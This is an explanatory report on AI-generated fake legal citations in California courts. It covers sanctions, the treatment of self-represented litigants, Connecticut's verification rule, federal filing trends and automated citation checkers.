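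The usual penalties are also poorly suited to prosecutors. If the court fines the office, county taxpayers will presumably pay. If it fines only Maxwell, the managers she says encouraged her to use AI will pay nothing. Defendants may never learn of other errors, and the California Public Defenders Association supported sanctions partly because prosecutors' mistakes are less likely to be discovered.

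### Do the penalties deter lawyers?

Section 128.7 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others from doing the same thing. A trial judge who wants to impose a much larger fine therefore has to believe that a smaller one would not deter them.

Fines in California's state courts do not seem to be rising. The first was the largest of the eight covered here:

| Case | Date | Amount |
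|---|---|---|
| *Noland* | September 2025 | $10,000 |
| *People v. Alvarez* | 2025 | $1,500 |
| *Schlichter* | 2025 | $1,750 |
| Farivar's brief | December 2025 | $7,500 |
| *Campos* | March 2026 | $5,000 |
| *Quinteros* | June 2026 (on appeal) | $6,000 |
| Floyd's brief | July 2026 | $1,500 |
| State Farm | 2026 | $999.99 |

This is a partial list. In its August story on Nevada County, CalMatters reported that Charlotin's database listed fines against 19 lawyers and self-represented litigants in California since *Noland*, and more than 130 known instances of AI falsehoods in the state's court filings overall.

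The amounts are also hard to predict. Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message* argues that how a lawyer responds when AI errors are discovered matters as much as the errors. But Mostafavi admitted everything and paid $10,000, while Bonar defended a fake case and paid $5,000. The number of fabrications probably explains some of the difference, since Mostafavi's briefs contained more than 20 and Bonar's relied on two cases.

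Federal judges sometimes go further. One in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, on top of sanctions that ended the case (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Another in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in an insurance dispute and made him pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

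The appellate lawyer Moskovitz (2026), in *Bad AI citations*, argues that the punishments look too small to stop fake law from becoming normal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lawyer saves three hours, worth $1,200 at $400 an hour, by not checking an AI-drafted brief. If 5% of unchecked briefs contain a fabrication and somebody notices half of them, the chance of getting caught is 2.5%. A $5,000 fine then costs the lawyer $125 per brief on average, far less than the $1,200 saved. The fine would have to be $48,000 to cancel out the saving.

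The lasting damage to a lawyer's reputation is usually worse than the fine. Mostafavi's name is now in a published opinion that other courts keep citing, and a disciplinary record can follow a lawyer for decades. A lawyer with a 2.5% risk of losing $500,000 in future income would face an expected loss of $12,500, which is a good reason to check the brief. This is why it matters more that the $999.99 sanction in the State Farm case fell one cent below the $1,000 threshold for reporting to the State Bar than how much the lawyer had to pay.

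A penalty cannot deter people who do not know they are taking a risk, and Mostafavi and Maxwell both said they had not known they were. The Nevada County errors came in the same season as *Noland*, so news of its published warning and $10,000 fine evidently did not reach everyone who needed it.

The number of cases has been rising, but so has AI use, so the increase does not prove that penalties have failed. If lawyers filed 10,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 40,000 the next, and courts found fabrications in 50 and then 100 of them, the count would double while the rate fell from 0.5% to 0.25%. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake citations, which increases the count even if lawyers are behaving better. And a ruling often comes months after the brief, so some lawyers fined after *Noland* had filed their papers before it.

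A fairer test would be to check every citation in random samples of lawyers' motions from before and after *Noland*. With 1,000 motions from each period, a drop from 3% to 1% in the share containing fabrications would be easy to see. The work would be tedious, but a court or law school could do it with a legal database and a few research assistants.

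## How do courts treat people without lawyers who rely on AI?

California courts hold people without lawyers to the same rules as lawyers, and blaming a chatbot does not excuse a fake citation. But appeal courts have often only warned people. They imposed the large penalties on a woman who had brought a frivolous appeal and a couple who gave contradictory explanations. All of these decisions came before the Stanford study.

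### The same rules, with some help from the judge

In *Rappleyea v. Campbell* (1994), the California Supreme Court wrote that special treatment for people who represent themselves would lead to "a quagmire in the trial courts" and be unfair to the other side. The café owner therefore has the same deadlines and page limits as the contractor's lawyer, and the same duty to support her arguments with real law.

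The self-represented defendants in *Rappleyea* won. A court clerk had told them the wrong filing fee, so the court rejected their answer and they missed the deadline. The California Supreme Court set aside the default judgment because of the clerk's mistake, not because they had no lawyer. A chatbot's mistake would almost certainly not justify the same relief, since people have much better reason to trust a clerk about the court's own fees. It is less clear how courts would treat a mistake by a chatbot that the court itself runs.

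California's code of judicial ethics also lets a judge take reasonable steps to enable a self-represented litigant to be heard. For example, the judge might explain to the café owner what a demurrer is, postpone a hearing so that she can prepare, or overlook a formatting mistake. But the judge can't write her arguments for her.

### Which duties apply without a lawyer

Section 128.7 applies to the café owner whenever she signs a court paper. It protects clients who have lawyers from some fines for their lawyers' mistakes, but she is responsible for the law as well as the facts. She gets the same 21 days to withdraw or correct a paper, so if the contractor's lawyer serves her with a sanctions motion over a fake case, she should withdraw the citation at once.

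SB 574 requires only lawyers to disclose AI use, protect confidential information and personally verify citations. The State Bar can't discipline people without lawyers either, because they have no law license. Courts therefore have less power to deter them, since lawyers usually suffer more from the damage to their careers than from the fine. In Santa Clara, local Rule 10 still requires people without lawyers to review a chatbot's work for errors.

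Case law has partly closed the gap on citations. The most important decision is the California Court of Appeal's *Sheerer v. Panas* (2026), a child support dispute from San Mateo County. *Noland* had warned lawyers that they must read and verify every citation, and *Sheerer* extended that warning to self-represented litigants. The court called verification a requirement for everyone responsible for a brief "filed in this Court", so it is a little unclear how strictly a trial judge would apply the requirement to the café owner's opposition. Section 128.7 requires only a reasonable inquiry, but it's hard to see how anyone could make one without looking up the case.

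### What happened to people who cited fake cases

Thomas Panas, the father in *Sheerer*, wrote his appeal brief with an AI tool. The brief cited at least two cases that do not exist, attributed invented quotations to real cases, and had no page numbers. In it, Panas also asked the court to send the case back so that the trial judge could consider sanctions against his ex-wife. Panas said he had not knowingly submitted false information, and the court replied that he didn't know it was false because he hadn't checked.

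The court disregarded his whole brief and ruled against him. This probably made little difference to the result, because the trial judge had left his bonuses and stock out of the support calculation, and the state's child support department agreed with his ex-wife that this was wrong. The court could also have fined him but chose not to, because he had admitted the error and a fine would not be in his children's best interest. (His salary alone was $19,640 a month, so not everyone without a lawyer is poor.)

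The court published the part of its opinion on AI, so lower courts must follow it. Five other appeals ended in unpublished decisions, which litigants generally can't cite as precedent:

- In a decision reported in September 2025, a court in the Fourth District declined to sanction a self-represented litigant who had cited fictitious cases. It warned that others "may not be so fortunate", according to SoCal Appellate's *No AI sanctions here* (2025).
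- In December 2025, a court dismissed three appeals by Aparna Vashisht-Rota, who was fighting a defamation judgment of about $9 million. The California Court of Appeal's *Howell Management Services, LLC v. Vashisht-Rota* (2025) held that one of them was frivolous. She had to pay about $59,000 to her opponent and $15,000 to the court, partly because her briefs contained AI hallucinations, according to Cal Attorneys Fees' *Appeal Sanctions*.
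- In February 2026, the California Court of Appeal's *Hall v. Superior Court* (2026) found that at least 11 of Anthony Hall's authorities did not exist or did not support his argument. It admonished him and warned that it could strike such filings in future.
- In March 2026, a man suing his former lawyer cited three cases that were apparently nonexistent or miscited. The California Court of Appeal's *Kuigoua v. Sacks* (2026) imposed no sanction because his brief was "otherwise comprehensible", but said that he would probably face one if he did it again.
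- In August 2026, a court ordered a married couple to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026). They had apologized, but contradicted themselves when they explained what had happened, as another post from Cal Attorneys Fees reports. The case is *Varma v. The Bank of New York Mellon*.

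Courts do not always hold self-represented litigants to quite the same standard as lawyers, even when they say they do. When the other side pointed out Hall's fake authorities, he insisted that they were "accurate, controlling, and properly cited". He still fared better than Roxanne Chung Bonar, the lawyer in the dispute over the dog, whom the court fined $5,000 after she also defended a fake case that her opponent had exposed.

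Some leniency makes sense for a first mistake, since the café owner may never have heard of *Noland*. But a warning deters someone only if the next judge knows about it. Courts report lawyers' larger fines to the State Bar, while a warning to a self-represented litigant may appear only in an unpublished opinion. If a court in Sacramento warned the café owner and she then cited another fake case in San Jose, the judge there might well treat it as her first.

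The total of about $74,000 in the *Howell* case is more than seven times the fine in *Noland*, but it is a poor guide to the penalty for a fake citation because Vashisht-Rota had also pursued a frivolous appeal. The *Varma* case is more worrying for an ordinary litigant. The trial court still had to set the amount, but 40 hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour would come to $16,000, more than any of the state court fines on lawyers in the table above.

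All six decisions come from appeals courts, where a litigant has no 21-day period to correct a filing. The café owner would probably get more chances in a trial court. If the judge disregarded her opposition to the demurrer because it cited fake cases, he would still have to decide whether her complaint stated a valid claim, so she might win anyway. Having her opposition disregarded would be much more dangerous on a motion for summary judgment, where she has to show the judge that she has enough evidence for a trial.

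### When someone needs permission to sue

A court can declare a person who keeps bringing hopeless cases a "vexatious litigant". The California Court of Appeal explained the most common test in *Ingraham v. Gonzalez* (2026), which did not involve AI. The person must have lost at least five cases without a lawyer in the previous seven years, not counting small claims. An appeal counts as a separate case, and a lawsuit that the plaintiff drops also counts toward the five.

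A person can reach five losses quickly. Mark Ingraham lost three appeals and three petitions to the appeal court within about eight months. The court ordered him to get permission before filing any new case without a lawyer. A presiding judge or justice may give permission only if the case appears to have merit and he isn't bringing it to harass someone or cause delay. The judge can also require him to put up money to protect the defendant.

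Another route seems more relevant to chatbots. Under the statute, as reproduced on the website of MCLE, a legal education provider, a person also qualifies by repeatedly filing "unmeritorious motions, pleadings, or other papers" in a single case. The time needed to write each motion used to discourage most people from filing many, but a chatbot can draft ten in an afternoon. If the café owner lost her case and then asked the judge eight times to reconsider, each time with a new AI-drafted brief, she could qualify without ever suing anyone else.

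None of the six litigants who cited fake cases was ordered in those decisions to get permission before filing a complaint, and one fake citation would not justify such an order. But these orders are one of the few ways a court can screen a complaint before anyone has to respond to it. A clerk can't normally turn away a weak complaint but must refuse one from a person who needs permission and doesn't have it. The Judicial Council of California's *Vexatious Litigant List* (2024) collects these orders from courts across the state, including Santa Clara.

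### The courts' advice on using chatbots

California's courts advise people without lawyers on how to use AI rather than telling them to avoid it. *Using AI?*, a one-page California Courts handout from September 2025, says AI may help them draft court papers, fix grammar, understand legal words and organize their thoughts before they talk to a lawyer. It tells them to double-check everything, ask the AI for sources and check those too, and avoid entering private information. They remain responsible for whatever they file.

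This advice is sensible but incomplete. The handout leaves out invented cases and sanctions, the two things the café owner most needs to know about. She is also told to make sure the court allows her to use AI, but not how to find out. She would find nothing about it in San Francisco's local rules, and would have to read as far as page 103 of Santa Clara's.

The advice to ask for sources could backfire if she follows only half of it. A chatbot that has invented a case can also invent a date and page number for it. *Twigg*, the fake case in the dog dispute, became more convincing when Bonar supplied an exact decision date.

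*Using AI for Your Court Case?*, a California Courts page on the appeal courts' self-help website, repeats nearly all of the handout but leaves out the warning that AI translation can make mistakes, especially with legal words. This omission is unfortunate because people with limited English may benefit most from a chatbot but also have the most trouble spotting its errors.

Alameda County Law Library's checklist *AI Generated Court Document Next Steps* (July 2026) is more practical. It tells readers to look up each case name, quotation and citation in an official database or on a court website, confirm that the law is current and from the right jurisdiction, and compare the chatbot's description with the official text. It also warns that a court may reject a filing or impose sanctions over incorrect citations. The café owner can do most of this for free, since Google Scholar has most published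 California decisions and county law libraries usually offer a commercial database.

The checklist also includes a warning that conversations with AI are not confidential. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with a consumer AI tool were not privileged (Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff, *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026*, 2026). One reason was that the company's privacy policy let it keep and share what users typed. The café owner might have a better argument, because California courts let self-represented litigants claim work-product protection for material they prepare for a case. It is unclear whether this covers a conversation with a chatbot. That matters if she told the chatbot that the kitchen was partly her own fault, because the contractor's lawyer would want to see that admission.

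Courts also offer help that doesn't depend on AI. Each superior court has a self-help center, where staff explain procedures and forms but don't represent people or advise them on strategy. The state's online guide has more than 4,000 pages and over four million visitors a year, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Programs for Self-Represented Litigants* (2025). People can complete forms for a divorce, a small claims case, a restraining order or an eviction case at home or in a library.

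The Judicial Council also has a standard complaint form for contract disputes, with mostly boxes to tick and blanks to fill in. For a simple claim like the café owner's, the form is probably better than a ten-page complaint written by a chatbot, because it has no place to cite invented cases and the judge will know where to find everything.

### Connecticut's rule for everyone who files

Unlike SB 574, a Connecticut rule covers people without lawyers as well as lawyers. The state's judges issued it on June 23, 2026, effective immediately, according to Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a court document must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence the AI produced. A judge can punish a failure to do so with "a nonsuit or default judgment", so the filer can lose the case.

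Under a separate clause of the Connecticut rule, which Shattuck and colleagues quote, anyone who files a document represents that they have reviewed the rule and made "good faith, diligent efforts" to comply with it. This standard is more forgiving than the certification of accuracy in Santa Clara's Rule 10, because an honest effort is enough. The Connecticut rule also states that clerks and judges don't have to review filings for compliance.

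Connecticut's rule covers more people than SB 574 but fewer citations. SB 574's citation rule applies wherever a lawyer found the case, while Connecticut's applies only to what generative AI produced. A litigant who copied *Twigg* from a blog, as Bonar's cousin did, could argue that the Connecticut rule didn't apply to her. The rule's list of AI tools is dated, since it includes Google Bard, which Google has renamed, and Neeva, a search engine that shut down in 2023, but the words "and similar technology" should cover current tools.

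The best argument for covering everyone is that people without lawyers account for most of the known errors. Particle.news' *California and Connecticut Push New AI Verification Rules* counts 1,387 AI-related mistakes, 825 by self-represented litigants and 522 by lawyers, but doesn't name its source. The figures probably come from Damien Charlotin's database, which had 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026 and grew by about five a day after that. At the same pace, it would have reached 1,387 in early May. If so, the tally covers cases worldwide, not just in California. Vaquill's later analysis of the database's American cases attributed nearly the same share, 59%, to self-represented litigants.

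This share may exaggerate the difference between the two groups, because the tally includes only errors that somebody caught. Suppose self-represented litigants and lawyers each file 100 papers with fake citations. If opponents or judges catch 60 of the first group and 40 of the second, people without lawyers will appear to cause 60% of the problem when they cause half. Lawyers' fake citations could plausibly be caught less often, because an opponent without a lawyer is less likely to look them up.

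Even so, a rule that covers only lawyers leaves out a large part of the problem. California could copy Connecticut without waiting for the Legislature, because the Judicial Council can adopt statewide rules and isn't bound by Rule 3.20's limits on county courts. The council could also move fairly quickly. Law360 reported Connecticut's proposal on April 15 (Sawicki (2026), in *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations*), and the judges issued the rule about ten weeks later.

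A statewide rule would mainly make an existing duty easier to find, since section 128.7 and *Sheerer* already require people without lawyers to check their citations. But California should probably leave out the explicit threat to end the case. If the contractor did botch the kitchen, it would be excessive for him to win because of one invented citation in the café owner's brief, when the judge could just disregard the citation.

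### Does AI help people without lawyers?

Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford study, thinks many self-represented litigants use AI in place of an internet search or a trip to the library, Focal News reported on November 19, 2026. He said AI could improve their complaints "relative to not having much access to legal knowledge at all". That is the right comparison for the café owner, who was not choosing between a chatbot and a good lawyer. Even a mediocre complaint may be an improvement for her.

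Many people are in her position. Americans file about 20 million civil cases a year, and in 75% of them at least one side has no lawyer, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). Many defendants in eviction, debt and foreclosure cases never respond and lose by default. For them, the quality of the writing hardly matters, because a tenant who uses a chatbot to file a clumsy answer on time at least forces the landlord to prove the case.

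AI can also hurt people without lawyers when the other side uses it carelessly. According to a brief quoted in Government Technology, false citations "especially harm self-represented or disadvantaged parties", who may lack the time to check them and may assume that the opposing lawyer described the law honestly. If the café owner reads in the contractor's brief that five cases bar her claim, she might settle for very little without learning that two of them don't exist.

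Ho told reporters that AI might not invent a case but could "still craft a kind of argument that really shouldn't be relied upon". For example, a chatbot could support the café owner's negligence claim with *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory*, a 1979 decision in which the California Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor for negligence over a delayed renovation. The case is real and seems to fit, but that restaurant had no contract with the contractor, whom its landlord had hired. In 2022, in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, the same court held that a plaintiff generally can't use negligence to recover purely financial losses that arise from a contract with the defendant.

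She could check the name, page and quotation and still lose. No verification rule would help her much, because she would have to know that *Sheen* exists and matters. A lawyer would probably spot the problem quickly. A chatbot with access to a good legal database might too, if she asked it to attack her argument instead of supporting it.

Riana Pfefferkorn said that if AI helps people draft documents but not win, they "will really need to adjust their expectations" of it. There is good reason to expect AI to help more with drafting than with winning. A clear complaint may get the café owner past the demurrer, but at trial she will need the contract, photographs of the kitchen and perhaps another contractor to explain what went wrong. She will also have to answer questions without a chatbot's help.

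David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, favors court-provided tools that don't depend on complex legal reasoning. His team has worked with the Los Angeles Superior Court on two, according to Stanford HAI. One directs people without lawyers to suitable legal help. The other checks default judgments for legal errors before the court enters them, which could protect defendants who never showed up. Neither has to write a legal argument, so the risk of invented cases is much lower. But courts have limited technical staff, and a litigant who missed a deadline because of a court's own tool would have a much stronger claim to relief under *Rappleyea* than one who had trusted ChatGPT.

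## Do AI-drafted filings add to the courts' workload, and what can courts do about it?

AI-drafted filings could bring courts more cases, more documents in each case, or more checking of each document. In the federal courts, people without lawyers have brought many more cases since ChatGPT appeared, and there is more activity in each of those cases. Nobody seems to have measured how much extra checking AI-drafted filings require. The published figures for Santa Clara and San Francisco are too old and not detailed enough to show whether any of these increases have happened there.

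Stanford HAI warns that a wave of AI-generated cases could overwhelm courts, but its study can't show that one has arrived, because people who draft complaints with AI might have sued anyway. If all of them would have, the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting could rise from zero to a third without adding any cases.

### Filings and judges in the two counties

The table uses figures from the Judicial Council of California's *2026 Court Statistics Report* (2026) for July 2024 to June 2025. Judicial positions include commissioners and referees, who do some of the same work as judges.

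| | San Francisco | Santa Clara | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial positions | 55.9 | 82.0 | 2,012.8 |
| Filings of all kinds | 82,648 | 155,916 | 5,306,078 |
| Per position | 1,478 | 1,901 | 2,636 |
| Civil filings | 18,389 | 31,459 | 1,037,118 |
| Per position | 329 | 384 | 515 |
| Civil cases over $35,000 | 7,173 | 9,909 | 299,534 |
| Per position | 128 | 121 | 149 |

San Francisco and Santa Clara have relatively few filings per position, ranking 53rd and 49th of the 58 superior courts. But filings are a rough measure of workload, because a traffic ticket counts the same as a lawsuit that lasts three years. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Court operational metrics* page, infractions make up a very large share of filings and a small share of the work. In civil cases over $35,000, which probably produce most of the long motions, the two courts are much closer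 to the state average.

These figures don't show whether filings have risen since 2022, because the county tables cover a single year. A first step would be to compare them with the Judicial Council of California's *2023 Court Statistics Report* (2023), whose data run to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. That comparison would still miss the 2026 complaints in which the Stanford researchers found the most AI drafting. The report also counts judicial officers but not the clerks and research attorneys who would do most of the checking.

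San Francisco's court closed 13,771 civil cases that year, about 75 for every 100 filed. That might mean its backlog was growing, but the court was also changing its case management system, and one year of data can't show the cause.

It would be easy to wrongly blame AI for the rise in civil filings in the appeals courts. Civil appeals and petitions in the First District, which covers San Francisco and several other counties, rose from 922 in 2021–22 to 1,005 in 2024–25. The court had 1,105 in 2017–18, so it may just be recovering from the pandemic. In the Sixth District, which covers Santa Clara and its neighbors, the total reached 426, the highest in ten years. Most of that increase came before ChatGPT, when the number jumped from 267 to 385 in the year to June 2022.

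Elsewhere, civil caseloads are growing. NCSC's *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* uses preliminary figures from about 20 states and territories and finds that the growth is concentrated in contract disputes, small claims and debt collection. The café owner's suit is a contract dispute, so people like her could be contributing to the growth. But the Stanford study excluded debt collection suits, and Georgetown Law cites evidence that companies are using AI to file them in bulk. The study may therefore have left out one of the largest sources of extra cases.

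### More cases: the federal evidence

The federal courts have much better data. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) covers about 4.6 million civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. The share with a self-represented party stayed around 11% until 2022 and reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

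The increase came almost entirely from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in fields such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. The number of patent and securities cases, which need experts and long exchanges of evidence, barely changed. In all but six states, filings rose above their highest level in any year before ChatGPT. This is roughly what one would expect if chatbots had made complaints easier to write.

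*The New Pro Se* used about 2.8 million filings and found nearly the same rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, in the share of cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs. Its data overlap heavily with Shah and Levy's, so it is more a check on their calculations than independent evidence. Self-represented plaintiffs' filings grew by 55%, but total civil filings grew by only 2.9%, from 36,697 to 37,765 a quarter, because cases with lawyers fell slightly. Shah and Levy found a larger increase in total filings, 14.4%, partly because they compared fiscal 2025 alone with the earlier average.

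Both studies also looked at the text of complaints. Shah and Levy ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, or 1,600 in all. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and two of the 200 from 2023. The flagged share then climbed to 3.5% for 2024 and 10.5% for 2025, and reached 18.0% among complaints from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true share for early 2026 could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The 18.0% estimate is probably too low, because the archive they used contains too few complaints from people without lawyers and Pangram works poorly on court papers without tuning.

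*The New Pro Se* scored self-represented plaintiffs' complaints on three features of the writing instead of using commercial detectors. The complaints came from civil rights cases and a group of other cases based on statutes. It subtracted the share of complaints from before ChatGPT that scored above its threshold from the share of later complaints that did. The difference was 13.9 percentage points for complaints that people wrote freely instead of filling in a court form. This is far below the 72% that the Stanford researchers found among self-represented litigants in Santa Clara in 2026, but it averages the years from late 2022 to 2025, when fewer people used chatbots.

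### Did AI cause the rise?

Georgetown Law objects that Shah and Levy's data can't show that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group without it for comparison, and Shah and Levy write that they do not claim to identify a causal effect. But the objection is fair, because they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion.

Georgetown's alternative explanations are weaker. It argues that household debt was growing, and that people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. But people who get sued are defendants, and the number of cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Hardship could still push some plaintiffs to sue without a lawyer, for example to stop a foreclosure, but the main mechanism Georgetown describes doesn't fit the data.

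It also suggests that people had to bring their own cases because federal agencies cut back consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025. This could explain part of that year's jump. However, the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% in fiscal 2023 to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, before the change of administration. That was more than half of the total rise to 16.8%.

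A later study, *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026), compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in 89 federal districts, since prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. A change that affected both groups equally, such as more helpful clerks, would cancel out. By fiscal 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases than in the petitions, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends.

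The comparison with prisoners is weaker evidence than it seems. Most prisoners already file without lawyers, so the share who do has little room to rise. The comparison also can't rule out causes that affect only people outside prison, such as car loans and mortgages, and most of Georgetown's explanations are of this kind.

*The New Pro Se* reports that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it, so the additional cases make up about 35% of the later total. If AI drafting accounted for all of them, at least 35% of the later complaints should show signs of it, but the study flagged 13.9% in the categories it examined. Either its measure misses most AI drafting, or many people asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then wrote the complaint themselves, or something other than AI drew the additional plaintiffs to court. I think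 the first two explanations are quite likely to be partly true, but nobody has tested them.

AI probably explains a good part of the federal rise, because no competing explanation fits as well with both the timing and the concentration among plaintiffs in document-heavy cases. But a court that asked for money by saying AI had caused a 50% increase in self-represented cases would be claiming more than these studies can support.

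### More paper in each case

Shah and Levy matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which record each motion, response, order or hearing date in a court's log. For their main results, they compared the first 180 days of cases from before ChatGPT with the first 180 days of cases from the second quarter of 2025, in the 54 of 94 federal districts with full records.

| | Before | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
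|---|---|---|---|
| Entries per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Entries per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |
| Total self-represented entries per court | | | +158% |

Most of the 158% increase in entries came from the number of cases. Each case produced 1.38 times as many entries and the total was 2.58 times as large, so there must have been about 1.87 times as many cases. For a federal court, the extra cases therefore added more work than the extra entries in each case.

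The increase in docket entries in cases with lawyers suggests that AI has made drafting easier for both sides, though it could also mean that lawyers have more to respond to. But docket entries are a crude measure, because a one-line scheduling order counts the same as a 15-page brief. California's page limits would keep AI from making each brief much longer, so any added paperwork would mostly have to come from additional motions.

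The additional federal cases take about as long to end as the earlier ones. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% after. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown interprets the fall in losses as a possible sign that self-represented litigants are doing better, but that is hard to reconcile with the rise in dismissals. It seems safer to conclude that the average case is about as strong as before.

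*The New Pro Se* reports that judges dismissed 61.1% of the cases with AI-flagged complaints and 53.6% of the unflagged ones, and that the flagged cases tended to end at an earlier stage. The two studies are compatible, because if 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point. The flagged complaints did worse even though they cited more authorities, which made them look more professional. AI may have made these complaints worse, or people whose cases no lawyer would take may have turned to it.

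An early dismissal saves the court some work, but a judge still has to read the complaint to dismiss it. The flagged complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers, so vexatious-litigant orders would do little to reduce the number of such complaints.

### Would the same thing happen in a county court?

Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, because suing without a lawyer is harder in federal court. They note that the federal filing fee of $405 is about double the state court median, and that federal complaints have to meet a higher standard. The point about fees doesn't apply to California, where filing fees are comparable to the federal fee.

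There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect on judges in Santa Clara and San Francisco than in federal court, where a judge may have to decide early whether a complaint is plausible. In Santa Clara, the café owner's complaint can sit in the file for about 180 days unless somebody asks for a ruling. If the contractor pays in that time, the judge will have done almost no work on it. California also offers a tick-box form for contract disputes, so writing a complaint was never as hard for her as it would be for someone drafting a federal civil rights complaint.

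Many self-represented people in county courts are defendants in eviction and debt cases, while the growth in federal courts came from plaintiffs. AI could still add to the county courts' work, because a tenant who would once have lost by default may now file an answer, and the court then has to hold a trial. These extra trials would not appear in any count of new cases, and they would be a good thing even though they take up the court's time.

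So the direction of the federal results probably carries over to the two counties, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to them.

### How long does it take to check the citations?

Suppose a Santa Clara judge hears 12 motions a week, and that the briefs on each motion cite 30 cases in total. A research attorney needs five minutes to find each case and read the relevant page. The calculation is:

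30 citations × 5 minutes × 12 motions = 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours a week

All of these numbers are invented, but they are not extravagant, and they would take up most of one attorney's week for one judge. There are cheaper ways to check:

| What the attorney does | Citations per motion | Minutes each | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the relevant page of every case | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Confirms only that every case exists | 30 | 1 | 6 |
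| Reads the relevant page of five cases chosen at random | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Confirming that the cited cases exist would catch the filing in *Twigg* but miss most of the false quotations in *Noland*, which were attributed to real cases. The random check works well when a filer has made many errors but often misses a filer who has made only a few. If 20 of the 30 citations are false, it will almost certainly find at least one, but if only three are false, it has a 43% chance.

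Research attorneys have always spent some of this time reading the important cases, because lawyers misdescribed cases before ChatGPT too. If the attorney would have read 10 of the 30 cases anyway, AI adds 20 hours a week rather than 30.

Better chatbots have not clearly reduced the work of checking citations. Liu and colleagues gave eight successive versions of free ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to look up. If a brief goes from 10 citations with a 5% error rate to 30 with a 2% error rate, the expected number of false citations rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and there are three times as many citations to check. The latest models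 may well do better than those tested.

AI can also save the reader time. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that AI can make an otherwise incoherent filing legible. A judge searching ten handwritten pages for the legal claim would probably accept some risk of a false citation in exchange for numbered paragraphs. If a clear complaint saves the judge 20 minutes, the judge can check four citations in that time, and many complaints cite no cases at all. A web search found no judge who has said publicly that AI-assisted papers are easier to follow, though some surely think so. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 decision in which a federal court in Virginia made the opposite point, that AI helps people without lawyers write "voluminous pleadings" and makes false legal propositions more likely.

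### Automated citation checking

Software could do much of the citation checking. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson propose that courts screen papers when people file them, or even before. They also call for free public access to all case law, and for court guides that explain fake citations, the possible sanctions and how to check a citation.

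Their tests suggest that such screening would be useful but would make a lot of mistakes. GPT-5 found the most errors, 84.4%, but only 40.8% of its warnings were right. Claude Code, a software agent from Anthropic running the model Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its warnings were right.

Those percentages would look worse in a real court, because about a quarter of the citations in the test were false. If each warning concerned a different citation, the results imply that Claude Code wrongly flagged about 6% of the sound citations and GPT-5 about 40%. The judge in the example receives 360 citations a week. Suppose four of them are false:

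| Checker | False citations found | False alarms | Hours to check the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (attorney reads every case) | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Code | 2 or 3 | about 23 | about 2 |
| GPT-5 | 3 or 4 | about 142 | about 12 |

About nine in ten of Claude Code's warnings would be wrong, but each false alarm would take the attorney only five minutes, and the software would still cut 30 hours of work to two. The errors it misses are the more serious problem. But a court that can't spare 30 hours isn't checking everything now, so the realistic comparison is with a spot check, which also misses errors.

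The checkers do best on the crudest errors. In an earlier version of the results, GPT-5 caught every citation to a nonexistent case and 97.1% of those that attached one case's name to another's volume and page. It did much worse on wrong page numbers, mainly because free databases often leave out official page numbers. Gaps in those databases also cause false alarms. Of 132 correct citations in the test that were missing from the free database CourtListener, GPT-5 flagged a quarter as false, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two-thirds. A court could reduce both problems by connecting the checker to a commercial legal database.

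The test also used short excerpts with a median of two citations, and GPT-5 ran out of its allotted steps in 29.5% of them. A whole brief would be harder to check. But newer models are already available, so a court that bought a checker today could probably get better results.

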